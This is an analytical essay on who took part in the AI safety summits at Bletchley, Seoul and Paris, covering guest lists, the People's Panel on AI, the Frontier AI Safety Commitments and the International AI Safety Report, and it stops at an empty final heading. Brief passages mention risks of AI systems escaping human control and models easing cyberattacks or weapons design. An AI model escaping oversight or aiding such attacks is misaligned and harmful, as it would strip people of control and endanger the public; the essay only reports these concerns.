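No one seriously disputes that the organisers gave most attention to catastrophic risks. Two weeks before the summit, Sunak was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*). In a speech on 26 October, he argued that people did not need to lose sleep over the danger of extinction yet, but that the consequences would be serious enough to justify the focus. Clifford later told MPs that the summit had concentrated "in particular on catastrophic risk".

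The participants discussed present risks as well as remote ones. According to the UK government's summaries, those at the roundtable on misuse concluded that models such as GPT-4 already made cyberattacks and the design of biological or chemical weapons slightly easier for less skilled attackers. Another roundtable covered loss of human control, the risk behind much of the talk about extinction. Its participants concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule one out for future models. They raised the possibility of restricting or even pausing some frontier development.

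The roundtable on AI's integration into society came closest to the letter's concerns. It covered elections, inequality, crime and online safety. The participants concluded that existing frontier AI posed an "existential threat" to democracy, human rights and equality, borrowing a term from the debate about human extinction. They wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property applied, and to test models in the settings where people use them.

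The organisers did address harm to society by adding a roundtable, but it was about frontier AI, and most of the examples in the letter are not. An employer can dismiss people with a fairly simple scoring program, and a police force can recognise faces without a frontier model. Dutch officials built their child-benefit system years before ChatGPT. None of the eight published summaries mentions dismissals, policing or welfare.

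The government answered that it was dealing with those systems elsewhere. The British Academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023), a note of its roundtable with the government, explains that officials were consulting more widely because the summit's scope was frontier safety. But consultation matters less than international negotiation, and only frontier safety got the attention of heads of government and an agreement with developers.

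Some guests feared that the choice of subject would also affect what politicians did at home. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Scientific American (*AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*) that the focus on long-term harms might distract from the effects AI was already having on people's rights. By contrast, four British academies called for systems to deal with both near-term effects and existential risk in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *UK National Academies joint statement on the UK's AI Safety Summit*.

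Clifford rejected the distinction between short-term and long-term risks because he expected much more powerful models within a year. He also told the chair of the Commons committee that he considered unacceptable bias a safety risk. Yet when the chair asked where agreement had been hardest to reach, one of the issues he named was whether bias, discrimination and unequal economic effects should count as safety issues. He said governments had left Bletchley with "a broad range of views" on that. The letter's signatories were right that the subject of the summit was still contested, but many of the people at Bletchley did not share their judgement that the risks were "remote".

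### How much influence the companies had

Nolan and Maryam wrote that the guest list came "overwhelmingly" from a narrow section of the AI industry. This was an exaggeration, since industry had a third of the entries, fewer than academia and civil society together. But the number of entries is a poor measure of influence, and the companies had much better access to the second day's talks with leaders.

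The official summary of those talks did not name the civil society representatives, but Kak was one of them. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, told government leaders and company executives that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room today". Byline Times had expected civil society to have no place that day, so the organisers did slightly better than their critics had predicted.

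Kak argued that AI was concentrating power in a few companies. Building ever larger models requires chips, cloud computing, data and money, and a handful of firms control most of them. She named Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. She wanted people who represented the public to lead the discussion, not just speak in it, in place of companies with a direct financial interest in its outcome. She welcomed independent testing before release but called the companies' voluntary agreement fragile until legislators wrote it into law, and she asked what would happen to systems already on the market.

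Clifford answered the accusation that large companies had captured the process by repeating his argument that the summit put them under more scrutiny than small firms. That was a fair answer, since the new tests applied to the developers of the most powerful models and not to small firms that used them. The companies also faced criticism in the first-day discussions. Van Huffelen said that developers had admitted they did not know exactly what their products were doing, and that their safety policies reminded her of schoolchildren marking their own homework. She said many people from NGOs, research institutes and governments had told the companies that this was not good enough.

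The outcome suited the companies fairly well. They accepted government testing but no legal obligation. In his October speech, Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate, because his government had a presumption in favour of innovation. The companies need not have persuaded him, since the government had already taken that approach in its White Paper on AI.

The Citizens also investigated the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team that presented research at the summit and became the AI Safety Institute. The organisation's *The People's AI Summit* alleged that taskforce members had conflicts of interest involving large technology companies. It also objected that several belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Such connections are a reason for officials to declare their interests,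 but they do not show that a company wrote any part of the agenda, and belief in effective altruism is not a financial conflict of interest.

Cori Crider, a lawyer who co-founded the campaign group Foxglove, said that no regulators were at the summit and asked who would enforce safety. The list of participants includes no regulatory agency, although a government could have brought one in its delegation. The summit produced promises by companies rather than rules for them, which is consistent with regulators being absent. There is good evidence that the companies had privileged access, but little that they controlled what the government did as a result.

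### What the organisers kept secret

Although the meeting was closed, the UK government had published its *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023) and the programme by mid-October. It had promised to publish the conclusions of each roundtable, and did so on the day of the discussions. The roundtable chairs also reported back in a livestream at the end of that day.

The critics' complaint about the guest list is much stronger. The list appeared only on the eve of the summit, two weeks after The Citizens had asked for it and one day after the open letter. The department argued that summit organisers do not normally confirm attendees early. That partly justifies withholding the names of presidents and ministers, whose plans change and who need protection, but it is a poor reason to withhold the names of universities and charities, or the criteria for choosing them.

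This delay also weakened the public argument. Hare thought civil society would be absent, Byline Times thought it would miss the second day, and Labour was passing on what its contacts had heard. Publishing the list earlier would have disproved some complaints and given unions time to press for a place. The department is partly responsible for the exaggerations that Mian later blamed on press reports.

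### The organisers' case

Clifford and Mian set out the official defence, which depended partly on timing, to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November. Clifford said OpenAI had spent about six months testing GPT-4 before release, when it had no significant competitor with a similar product. With several companies in the market, every month of testing would delay sales. Governments also had to check for risks to national security that companies lacked the knowledge to assess. UN processes were traditionally slow, so the British wanted a meeting within weeks and another six months later.

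A narrow subject helped them meet that deadline. Mian argued that existing British regulators could deal with the use of AI in their own fields, but that the most powerful models were not understood well enough before release. Covering every effect of AI on work, policing and welfare would have required a different, much larger conference and might have delayed the agreement on testing.

China's attendance was another reason to keep the discussion focused. Some Conservative MPs opposed inviting China, and Japan reportedly did too. Huw Roberts, writing in the same RUSI collection as Hare, replied that democracies already had forums without China. He argued that if democracies agreed to stop AI systems from giving out dangerous biological information, people could still get it from Chinese models. Clifford called bringing China to the table a huge step forward, and said that finding common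 ground had meant keeping the declaration fairly general. Inviting critics of the Chinese government, such as Amnesty, might have made Beijing less willing to come, though that is conjecture.

Privacy probably also encouraged companies to speak frankly. Clifford said that participants had asked them "tough questions", and van Huffelen's account of what the developers admitted supports his claim.

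This is a strong case for a small, quick and private summit about frontier models, but a weaker one for leaving out unions. The first day's discussions already included more than 100 people from very different organisations, some of them severe critics of the industry, alongside Chinese officials and company executives. Two or three union representatives would not have changed the character of those meetings. The discussions were also not very confidential, since van Huffelen described the companies' admissions to journalists the same day.

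In Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*, Julian David, the head of the trade association techUK, wondered whether governments would do better to meet only "people like us" and concluded that they would not. He was talking about China, but his reasoning unintentionally supports the critics. If a summit benefits from hearing a government with very different values, it could presumably hear from the TUC too.

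The committee also examined whether other parts of government were dealing with the harms that the summit left out. Greg Clark, its Conservative chair, pointed out that public bodies had published only six reports under the government's voluntary standard for disclosing their use of algorithms. He asked who would stop faked videos from disrupting an election. Mian named the Electoral Commission but could not say whether it had the necessary powers. The government had no plans for an AI bill, although Mian said it would reconsider if regulators found gaps. Leaving present harms to other institutions is sound only if they can act, and a week after the summit the department could not yet show that all of them could.

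### The divide within civil society

Much of the dispute was between groups that wanted different things from AI policy. Organisations such as the Centre for AI Safety concentrate on future systems that might help someone build a biological weapon or escape human control, while groups such as Liberty and the TUC concentrate on surveillance, discrimination and working conditions. The guest list included six AI safety organisations and no unions, so many people understandably thought the government had taken sides.

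Some critics considered the catastrophic risks a distraction. Abeba Birhane, an adviser on AI accountability at the Mozilla Foundation, said the day before the summit that talk of extinction had no scientific basis and helped developers evade responsibility for existing harms. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, told the summit that nobody in the room knew for certain whether the next increases in computing power would bring new dangers, and that he worried progress could outrun society's ability to protect itself. That uncertainty is a reason to investigate, but it does not settle how a government should divide its attention between a possible catastrophe and a harm it can already document.

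The two camps were closer on policy than this exchange suggests. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, signed the guests' joint statement alongside the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. The statement called for legal liability and for independent testing, which people can support whether they worry about uncontrollable models or biased ones. Its signatories argued, as the open letter's signatories had, that dealing with current harms would prepare governments for later ones.

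The guests came from both camps, so a preference for one kind of risk does not explain the guest list very well either. They shared an expertise in AI, since they published research on it and employed people who could discuss it with officials and engineers. The government preferred people who had already thought about the subject, which suited research groups from either camp but not organisations whose main claim to a place was that they answered to many members.

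Expertise does not fully explain the choices either. Amnesty had investigated the Dutch benefits system in detail but had no place, and unions had their own specialists on AI in the workplace. Mary Towers, a policy officer at the TUC, told a meeting the day before the summit how employers were using AI to recruit, direct and assess staff. She wanted unions and employers to negotiate agreements on the data companies collect, the explanations they owe their workers, and the right to have a human review a decision. The researchers at Bletchley could recommend such agreements but, unlike the unions, had no members to negotiate for.

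## The public events held alongside the Bletchley summit

People without an invitation to Bletchley Park could go to the AI Fringe, a programme of talks and workshops that ran from 30 October to 3 November 2023. The main sessions took place at the British Library in London, with others elsewhere in the city and around Britain. The organisers meant the Fringe to complement the summit but ran it independently, according to AIhub's *AI Fringe* (2023).

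The AI and SocietyForum took place on 31 October at the Wellcome Collection, a museum in London. It was meant to bring civil society and AI experts together before the summit, according to *AI and Society Forum event* (2023), a notice from Monckton Chambers, the barristers' chambers of one of the speakers. The forum was not one of the government's four official preparatory events, and governments had already negotiated the Bletchley Declaration by then.

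### Who ran the AI Fringe and who came

The communications consultancy Milltown Partners ran the Fringe, according to Connected by Data (2024). In *The first AI Fringe*, the British AI company Faculty described itself as a founding partner. The event's final report, *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, lists 24 partners. About half were companies or business associations, including Accenture, Barclays, Google DeepMind and techUK. The rest were mostly research bodies and civil society groups. None was a trade union, although one partner, the Institute for the Future of Work, studies how technology affects workers. The report does not specify what each partner contributed, so it is unclear who paid for the event.

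Seven of the partners, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla, also appeared on the government's guest list under academia and civil society.

The Fringe's stated aims were to bring together industry, civil society and academia, help organisations understand AI, and give a platform to all communities, including "those historically underrepresented". Sessions on the first day covered the effects of AI on such communities and research in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. *AI Safety Summit Diary* (Neff, 2023) pictured the Labour MP Harriet Harman with Adrian Joseph, a board member of the insurer Direct Line, and Linda Bonyo, the founder of Lawyers Hub. Some people attended both the Fringe and the summit, and a small group of them met that week to discuss what should follow, according to another diary entry published by the Minderoo Centre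 for Technology and Democracy.

The Fringe also included the regulators who were missing from the summit's guest list. DRCF (2023), the forum through which British digital regulators cooperate, announced a panel at the British Library on 2 November with officials responsible for competition, communications, finance and data protection. These officials were better placed than the summit's guests to explain who would enforce AI rules in Britain.

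In the Fringe's final report, the industry and civil society contributors both wanted regulators to have more resources and powers, but they disagreed about how much new law this required. The industry contributors called the government's plan to rely on existing regulators "commendable". The civil society contributors wanted comprehensive legislation and argued that voluntary codes of the kind suggested at the summit did not make companies put safety first. They also complained that much of civil society's work depended on good will because it was underfunded.

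### How the People's Panel chose its members

The most ambitious attempt to involve the public was the People's Panel on AI. Connected by Data, one of the three coordinators of the open letter to Sunak, organised it in about six weeks. It modelled the panel on Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small group of residents studies a complicated ballot measure and explains it to other voters. Connected by Data wanted a similar group to review the summit and the Fringe. It could not get the panel into the invite-only summit, so it planned to use the summit's webcasts and published statements, as its *People's Panel on AI Progress Update* (2023) explains.

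The Mozilla Foundation was the project's main funder. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery (which promotes the use of AI in research), and the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public also supported it. Milltown Partners gave the panel access to the Fringe and had two seats on the project's ten-member advisory group.

The Sortition Foundation, which selects people for citizens' assemblies by lottery, drew a stratified random sample from the more than 490 people who expressed interest. It set targets for different kinds of people and drew names at random within them, so that even a small group would roughly resemble the population. According to Tennison and Davies's *Let's give people power over AI*, the criteria were age, gender, ethnicity and familiarity with AI, plus the region, deprivation and rural or urban character of each person's home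 area. Members included carers, civil servants and retired engineers.

The lottery drew only from people willing to spend most of a week in London discussing AI, so it probably favoured those who were already curious. The group was also too small to estimate what percentage of the public holds a given view, though it can show which arguments people find persuasive after having time to examine them.

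Sources differ on whether the panel had 11 or 12 members. The organisers planned for 12 and had recruited 11 by 21 October. Connected by Data's project web page, *People's Panel on AI*, records that 12 attended the first online meeting the following week. But after the final session, Davies thanked only 11 by name in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, so one member probably dropped out in between. The Kavli Centre (KCESP) counted the 12 people selected, while most later accounts count the 11 who finished.

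### Four days in London

The project page and two daily updates from Connected by Data, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* and *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (both 2023), describe most of the programme.

| Day | What the panel did |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 25 October | Met on Zoom for a two-hour introduction |
| Tuesday 31 October | Spent a half-day on first questions about trust, privacy and the data used to train AI models |
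| Wednesday 1 November | Attended Fringe sessions, tried generative AI tools and talked one to one with scientists at the Kavli Centre's Hopes and Fears Lab |
| Thursday 2 November | Heard Fringe sessions on the future of work, watched a recording of the summit's working groups reporting their conclusions, and deliberated |
| Friday 3 November | Reviewed the Fringe and the summit, finished the recommendations and presented them in person and online |

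Hopkins Van Mil, a firm that specialises in public deliberation, facilitated the discussions. The members had to summarise what they had learned, compare it with their hopes and expectations, imagine how the public might take part in decisions about AI, and make recommendations. They deliberated every day, and the facilitators later wrote up the flip charts and transcripts in a longer report.

According to Tennison and Davies, who both worked for Connected by Data, most members arrived afraid of AI. When they tried ChatGPT and it could not answer a question about that day's weather, they better understood that it was a model trained on older data. Several became more hopeful as they learned about such limits. They may well have gained a more accurate picture of AI, but much of their evidence came from an event whose partners included AI companies. The separate meetings with experts and the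 mixed advisory group made a one-sided programme less likely.

### The seven recommendations

On 3 November the panel presented seven recommendations:

1. A global governing body for AI that includes citizens, impartial experts and governments, with the Global South taking part in regulation.
2. A British system of governance with citizens "at the heart of decision making".
3. Efforts to raise awareness of AI in schools, homes, workplaces and communities, covering both risks and opportunities.
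4. Training to help people move into work alongside AI, perhaps through a fund to which employers contribute.
5. A continuing national conversation about AI, with the People's Panel kept in being.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs.
7. Transparency from everyone involved, for example through records like an aircraft's black box that investigators could open after something went wrong.

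The proposal for British governance would transfer the most power to citizens. Scientists, companies and civil society would supply evidence, and citizens would then work with the government on the decisions, an arrangement that Arnstein's terms class as partnership. The members asked for a continuing role, pointing out that the state already trusts jurors to make life-changing decisions.

Some of the other recommendations are so broad that almost any government could claim to follow them. The panel was more specific when it reviewed the week's events. It welcomed the attention to jobs, education and elections, but wanted more on climate change, current harms from social media and the power of technologists. It also wanted practical safeguards against AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. Unlike many campaigners and researchers that autumn, the members apparently saw no need to choose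 between present and catastrophic harms.

### The evaluation and the reactions

The organisers hired Anna Beckett as an independent evaluator before the panel reached London. Her work included an anonymous online survey for people following the project. The organisers wanted to use the results to adjust the process during the week and to record lessons. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which also supported the panel and had two seats on its advisory group, paid for the evaluation, so Beckett was independent of the organisers but not of all their partners.

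The members' published comments are very positive. Janet Wiegold, a member, said several of them called the experience life changing. She also called it exhausting, and said members woke at 3am to write down questions for the next day. When someone told the panel in one session that ordinary citizens could not understand the technology, she answered that the panel could still ask what value it had and whether society wanted it.

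Outside reactions were also warm. Antony Walker, the deputy head of techUK, said the presentation was the most important AI event for him to attend that week. Another audience member liked the recommendation on work because it was specific about training and taxes. Henrietta Hopkins, who led the facilitation, had worried that six weeks was too short for proper deliberation. She concluded that her team had kept to all its principles, and she began trying to use "lightning deliberation" in other projects.

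Most of these comments reached the public through the organisers, and people who chose to attend the presentation were probably sympathetic already. The comments are reasonable evidence that the discussions were serious and that the members valued them, but much weaker evidence of influence. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (Davies, 2023) reported that the evaluation was due to be finished about three weeks after the presentation. That was too soon to tell whether the recommendations would affect policy.

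### What happened to the recommendations

Two members presented the recommendations at techUK's Digital Ethics Summit in December 2023. Others joined discussions about AI in schools, and three took part in a session with representatives of 11 businesses. The panel, which had wanted a lasting national role, continued to meet online every month. The campaign group Connected by Data promised in its *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* to support these meetings until the end of March 2024 and asked for sponsors.

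There is little evidence that the British government used the panel's proposals. According to Tennison and Davies, officials or other government representatives were in the audience on 3 November. In March 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was listed alongside the panel as a contributor to *Nothing About Us Without Us* (2024), a conference presentation about including the public in innovation. The listing indicates contact with the department, but not that it adopted any of the proposals.

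The foreword to the AI Fringe report welcomed the attention to bias, privacy and skills in the government's response to consultation on its AI White Paper. Those subjects were already common in debates about AI, and participants in the official consultation before Bletchley had also raised discrimination and job losses. The overlap is weak evidence that the Fringe changed anything, and even weaker evidence that the panel did. Officials may have used the panel's recommendations without mentioning them, but at its event that March, Connected by Data still listed getting policymakers to take them seriously as one of the next challenges.

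### Public participation or a substitute for it

Supporters of such events can fairly claim that deliberation is feasible at short notice. Within six weeks, the organisers recruited a varied group, gave its members access to experts and obtained recommendations. Connected by Data said this cost a small share of what a large event does and urged future organisers to budget for it.

The People's Panel met too late to influence the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed on the panel's second day in London. The panel could only comment on AI policy in general, and it presented its recommendations the day after the summit ended. To influence a declaration, a panel would have to meet weeks earlier and see a draft, so that it could say which sentences it wanted to change.

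The opposing argument is that a parallel event makes a closed summit easier to defend, because the host can point to a lively public debate nearby without letting its critics in or answering them. The concern is reasonable, since the British government had already responded to the shortage of places by consulting people elsewhere. It is also relevant to the Paris and New Delhi summits, which had fringe events too.

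There is no good evidence that the government created the Fringe to keep critics away, and cancelling it would not have added seats at the summit. It did not silence critics either, since Connected by Data ran the panel and helped coordinate the open letter in the same week. Independence also let the panel criticise the summit and discuss social media, while a panel appointed by the government might have had to keep to frontier AI.

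The panel had no formal connection to the summit, which was a bigger problem than the separate venue. The British government could have let two panel members address the delegates or promised a written reply to the recommendations. Connected by Data conceded that such a review might make the public "voices and perspectives" rather than decision-makers.

At the summit, the panel did not reach even the first level on the scale of participation, because its members were not there. At the Fringe, they attended, spoke and produced their own text, but governments took no part in writing it and had no obligation to respond.

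The panel was also designed to be a cross-section of the public rather than to represent affected communities in particular. The lottery did not seek out people who had been fired or refused benefits by an automated system. The panel's eleven members could ask good questions about those systems, but they could not replace the unions and rights groups missing from Bletchley.

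## Seoul 2024 and Paris 2025: a smaller summit, then a much larger one

South Korea and the United Kingdom held the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired an online leaders' session on the first day and invited a few company heads to report on the promises they had made at Bletchley. Digital ministers met in person in Seoul on the second day, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*. A separate AI forum ran in the same building that day, as CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records. The hosts had always intended a "mini version" of Bletchley, according to a guest writer in UKTN's *Seoul summit must spotlight AI inclusivity crisis* (2024).

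### Who was on the Seoul list

The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 governments, 3 multilateral organisations, 9 bodies under "academia and civil society" and 18 companies and industry bodies. Sorted in the same way as the Bletchley guests, the nine are:

| Kind | Number | Bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, academies and research institutes | 4 | Chinese Academy of Science; Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology; Mila; Seoul National University |
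| Think tanks and policy institutes | 2 | Ada Lovelace Institute; Carnegie Endowment |
| AI safety organisations | 2 | Concordia AI; Future of Life Institute |
| Rights and public-interest groups | 1 | Humane Intelligence |

Academia and civil society made up 18% of the list, down from 38% at Bletchley, and companies outnumbered them two to one. Six of the nine academic and civil society groups had been at Bletchley. The newcomers were the two Korean universities and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI models. The AI Now Institute, Mozilla and the Algorithmic Justice League were no longer on the list, and there was still no trade union.

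The Seoul summit was smaller, and its hosts cut places for academia and civil society (from 46 to 9) more sharply than places for industry (from 40 to 18). The companies had an obvious reason to attend, because the leaders had asked developers to account for their promises. The hosts gave no comparable task to anyone who might have questioned the companies' answers.

On 14 May, a week before the Seoul summit, the British minister Michelle Donelan met more than 50 senior business representatives at an event hosted by techUK (2024) and told them she wanted the conversation to shape the government's approach. The heads of the British Academy and the Ada Lovelace Institute joined her on a panel. The companies wanted the talks to go beyond the safety of advanced models and cover practical matters such as whether countries would recognise one another's standards.

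### Twenty governments or 28

Some accounts put the number of governments at 28, the same as at Bletchley, rather than 20. The higher figure probably counts the parties to the ministers' closing text rather than the governments attending. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists 27 countries and the European Union. The Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* reported the total as "28 countries and international organizations", which could easily be misread as 28 countries attending.

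Eight of the countries in the statement are missing from the participants list: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. China is on the list but did not join the statement. Most likely, 20 governments took part and some others endorsed the text without sending a minister, although the list may be incomplete. The countries in the statement also differed from those that signed the Bletchley Declaration. Mexico and New Zealand had not signed the declaration, while Brazil and Ireland had signed it but did not join the Seoul statement.

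The leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration, had fewer backers. Ten countries and the European Union signed it on the first day, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

### What the hosts meant by inclusivity

The hosts made "inclusivity" one of the summit's three priorities, alongside safety and innovation. The British government defined it as "the equitable sharing of AI's opportunities and benefits". In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), Yoon presented it as a widening of the Bletchley agenda and mentioned the digital divide as a worry. Both governments were talking about who gains from AI, and a country or community could receive a fair share of the benefits without having any say in the rules.

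Six Korean organisations objected to this the day before the summit. They included the lawyers' association Minbyun, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and the digital rights group Jinbonet. In Minbyun's *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they welcomed the meeting but argued that real inclusion would treat developing countries and marginalised people as actors in AI governance, not only as beneficiaries or consumers. They wanted an open forum instead of "an elite club of a few developed countries".

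They also complained that the official website did not properly explain how the summit would work or who would take part, and that groups critical of the government's AI policies had not been invited. In the English version, they said the organisers had "inadvertently" undermined the value of inclusion, but in the Korean version they accused the organisers, without that qualifier, of damaging it from the start.

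The participants list supports the complaint about exclusion, because its only Korean entries outside government and industry are the two universities. It gives less support to the suggestion that the government kept out its critics in particular, since no friendlier Korean campaign group was there either. The six organisations were, however, in a dispute with one of the hosts, the science ministry. The ministry had defended a draft AI law without penalties by arguing that too much regulation would hold back industry. Minbyun and the others said this contradicted the ministry's stated aim of stopping the abuse of deepfakes.

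In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders affirmed "the importance of active multi-stakeholder collaboration" and committed to including a wide range of stakeholders in discussions of AI, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* reported. The declaration went further than the Bletchley text, but it set no number of places for civil society and no procedure that a group like Jinbonet could have invoked at the next summit.

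### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The summit's best-known result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen developers agreed to them, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, China Daily reported. Velasco and colleagues describe a transaction between states and companies, in which states secured a commitment from the companies to present their risk management frameworks at the next summit, in Paris.

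There seems to be no public account of who drafted the text or whether any university, charity or union saw it before the companies agreed to it. Outsiders may have commented informally. Zhipu AI joined although it was not on the participants list, so a company could join the agreement without being an official guest.

Who wrote the commitments matters because they lasted. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published or updated such frameworks, and Velasco and colleagues count the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the later rules that built on the summits' commitments. Groups that had no known part in the original wording therefore had to argue about rules partly based on it. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* recalls that after Seoul, experts and civil society groups said narrow corporate interests dominated the field of AI safety, and wanted mandatory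 commitments and a larger role for workers and others affected by the technology.

### The scientific report as another way in

Governments at Bletchley had also commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI. The second full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. The British government's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and the Canadian research institute Mila provide its secretariat.

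A team of more than 30 people writes the report, and specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then send a full draft to three sets of readers: a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers use the comments "where appropriate" and have full discretion over the content. They do not recommend policies.

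A civil society reviewer can therefore point to missing evidence or dispute an interpretation, but cannot insist on a change or add a demand for regulation. In their account of the process, Bengio and colleagues do not explain how they choose reviewers or mention any duty to answer comments they reject. Civil society groups also have no equivalent to governments' clear right to nominate people to the panel.

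The 2026 edition credits 30 civil society reviewers and 18 from industry. Eight of the 30 had been on the Bletchley guest list, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and RAND. The others come from a wider range of places and include the African Centre for Technology Studies, AI Safety Asia, the Equiano Institute and Türkiye's Artificial Intelligence Policies Association. But none of the 30 is a trade union or a general human rights organisation. One, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's software industry.

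Writing the report gives more influence than reviewing it, and some civil society organisations do both. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Carnegie Endowment, the Alan Turing Institute and the French non-profit SaferAI all reviewed the draft and had someone on the writing team. These are research organisations, and it is reasonable for a scientific report to rely on researchers, but the people with the most influence over the text therefore come from the same kind of organisation that did best at Bletchley.

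The report has also moved away from the subjects that rights groups work on. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition narrowed the scope to risks that arise from the most capable systems, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN scientific panel. It kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy, so a union would still have something to comment on, but a group that works on biased welfare systems would have much less.

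### How France prepared the Paris summit

France took over as host with different aims. As early as July 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that the French government had given frontier risks a lower priority to promote its own vision of AI governance. France organised the summit around five themes: AI in the public interest; the future of work; innovation and culture; trust in AI, which included safety; and global governance.

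The broader subject gave many more organisations a reason to come, and the French offered them several ways to take part before the summit opened on 10 February 2025.

| Channel | Who ran it | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Online consultation of citizens | Five research, civic and advisory bodies | 11,661 participants |
| Consultation of experts and organisations | The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance | More than 200 contributors |
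| Civil society meetings | Summit organisers | Five meetings, more than 500 organisations |
| Contact groups, one for each theme | Envoys whom the French government appointed | More than 700 participants |
| "Road to the Summit" events | Outside organisations whose proposals the organisers accepted | About 100 events around the world |

The organisers of the two consultations reported their own participant numbers. The French president's office gave the figures for the civil society meetings and the contact groups in a background text that IEU Monitoring (2025) republished. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) counts about 100 "Road to the Summit" events and puts the number of contact group participants at more than 800 instead of 700.

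### What citizens and experts asked for

The two consultations ran between September and December 2024. Their organisers were the AI and Society Institute at the École Normale Supérieure, the French Digital Council (which advises the government), The Future Society, the consultation platform Make.org and a research group at Sciences Po. The insurer AXA, the consultancy Capgemini Invent and the organisation Fathom supported the citizens' part, according to *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*.

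Anyone could go online to propose ideas for making AI serve the public good and vote on other people's. Participants cast 121,325 votes. The organisers accepted 502 of the 575 proposals and grouped similar ones. A proposal counted as popular if more than 60% of the votes on it were in favour, and as controversial if support was below 60% and more than 15% of voters opposed it. The organisers then applied stricter thresholds to pick out the clearest cases, which left 15 popular ideas and 9 controversial ones (*What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*, 2024).

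The participants were fairly cautious about AI. Popular ideas included monitoring its expansion, limiting it to specific uses and sectors, strengthening the law, protecting artists and preparing for job losses. Voters were divided about using AI in schools and in making public policy, spending public money to make it free for everyone, and banning it altogether.

These people chose to take part, so the percentages do not measure public opinion. The organisers also did not seek out people whom AI had harmed. The consultation reached about a thousand times as many people as the People's Panel in London, but its participants voted on short proposals rather than spending days questioning experts.

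The Future Society consulted academics, non-profits, unions and scientific bodies on five continents. Its *Citizens and Experts Unite* reported support for a report card on whether companies kept their commitments, clear thresholds for oversight, a task force on disruption to jobs, and efficiency standards to limit AI's energy use. Contributors also asked for new ways to give civil society and the Global South a meaningful part in governance. The organisers of both exercises worked "in partnership with" the summit and promised to pass the citizens' results to its working groups, but could not promise that governments would act on them.

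### The contact groups

The contact groups were potentially the most influential channel. They met regularly from the summer of 2024, and the French president's office made them responsible for "jointly building the Summit's outcomes". A steering committee, which met five times, set their general direction. It included representatives of some 40 countries and international institutions, and some from universities, companies and civil society. The contact group on global governance alone had 70 partners, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*.

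On the scale of participation, this would count as shaping the agenda, and perhaps as helping draft some of the summit's projects. The organisers also published the groups' membership, which the British did not do for their roundtable on civil society before Bletchley. Velasco and colleagues suggest the working groups and affiliated events as one possible model for hearing from people outside government.

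However, the envoys who led the groups answered to the French government. The totals combine companies, public bodies, researchers and NGOs, so they do not show how many members represented workers or campaigners. They also do not show whose suggestions were kept.

### Who could enter the main sessions

The Paris summit opened with a day-long forum in the Grand Palais exhibition hall for officials, companies, researchers, artists, journalists and civil society. Almost 1,000 people attended, according to AI for Good's *AI Action Summit report*, compared with about 150 at Bletchley. Heads of state and government held their plenary session the next day. More than 100 side events took place across the city at the same time, including a business day at the start-up campus Station F and an event on AI and democracy at the École Normale Supérieure.

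In the text that IEU Monitoring republished, the French president's office called its invitations to companies and civil society inclusive, and said it had chosen guests who were committed to the summit's aims and wanted to contribute to the debate. Taken literally, that is an odd test of inclusiveness, because it favours people who already agree with the host. But the organisers did admit critics, including European Digital Rights (EDRi), AlgorithmWatch and Access Now. Eric Manzi, deputy head of the International Trade Union Confederation, also gave a speech asking for workers to be protected and involved, according to Scoop's *AI Action Summit*.

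In DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025), Konstantinos Komaitis criticised the summit, writing that civil society organisations had found it extremely difficult to get a ticket, that governments did not deal directly with outsiders on the first day, and that they met behind closed doors on the second. His description of the second day fits the official programme well, but his remark about the first is hard to reconcile with it, because the programme included government representatives in the forum. France admitted far more people but still kept the guests separate from the leaders.

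### What reached the final statement

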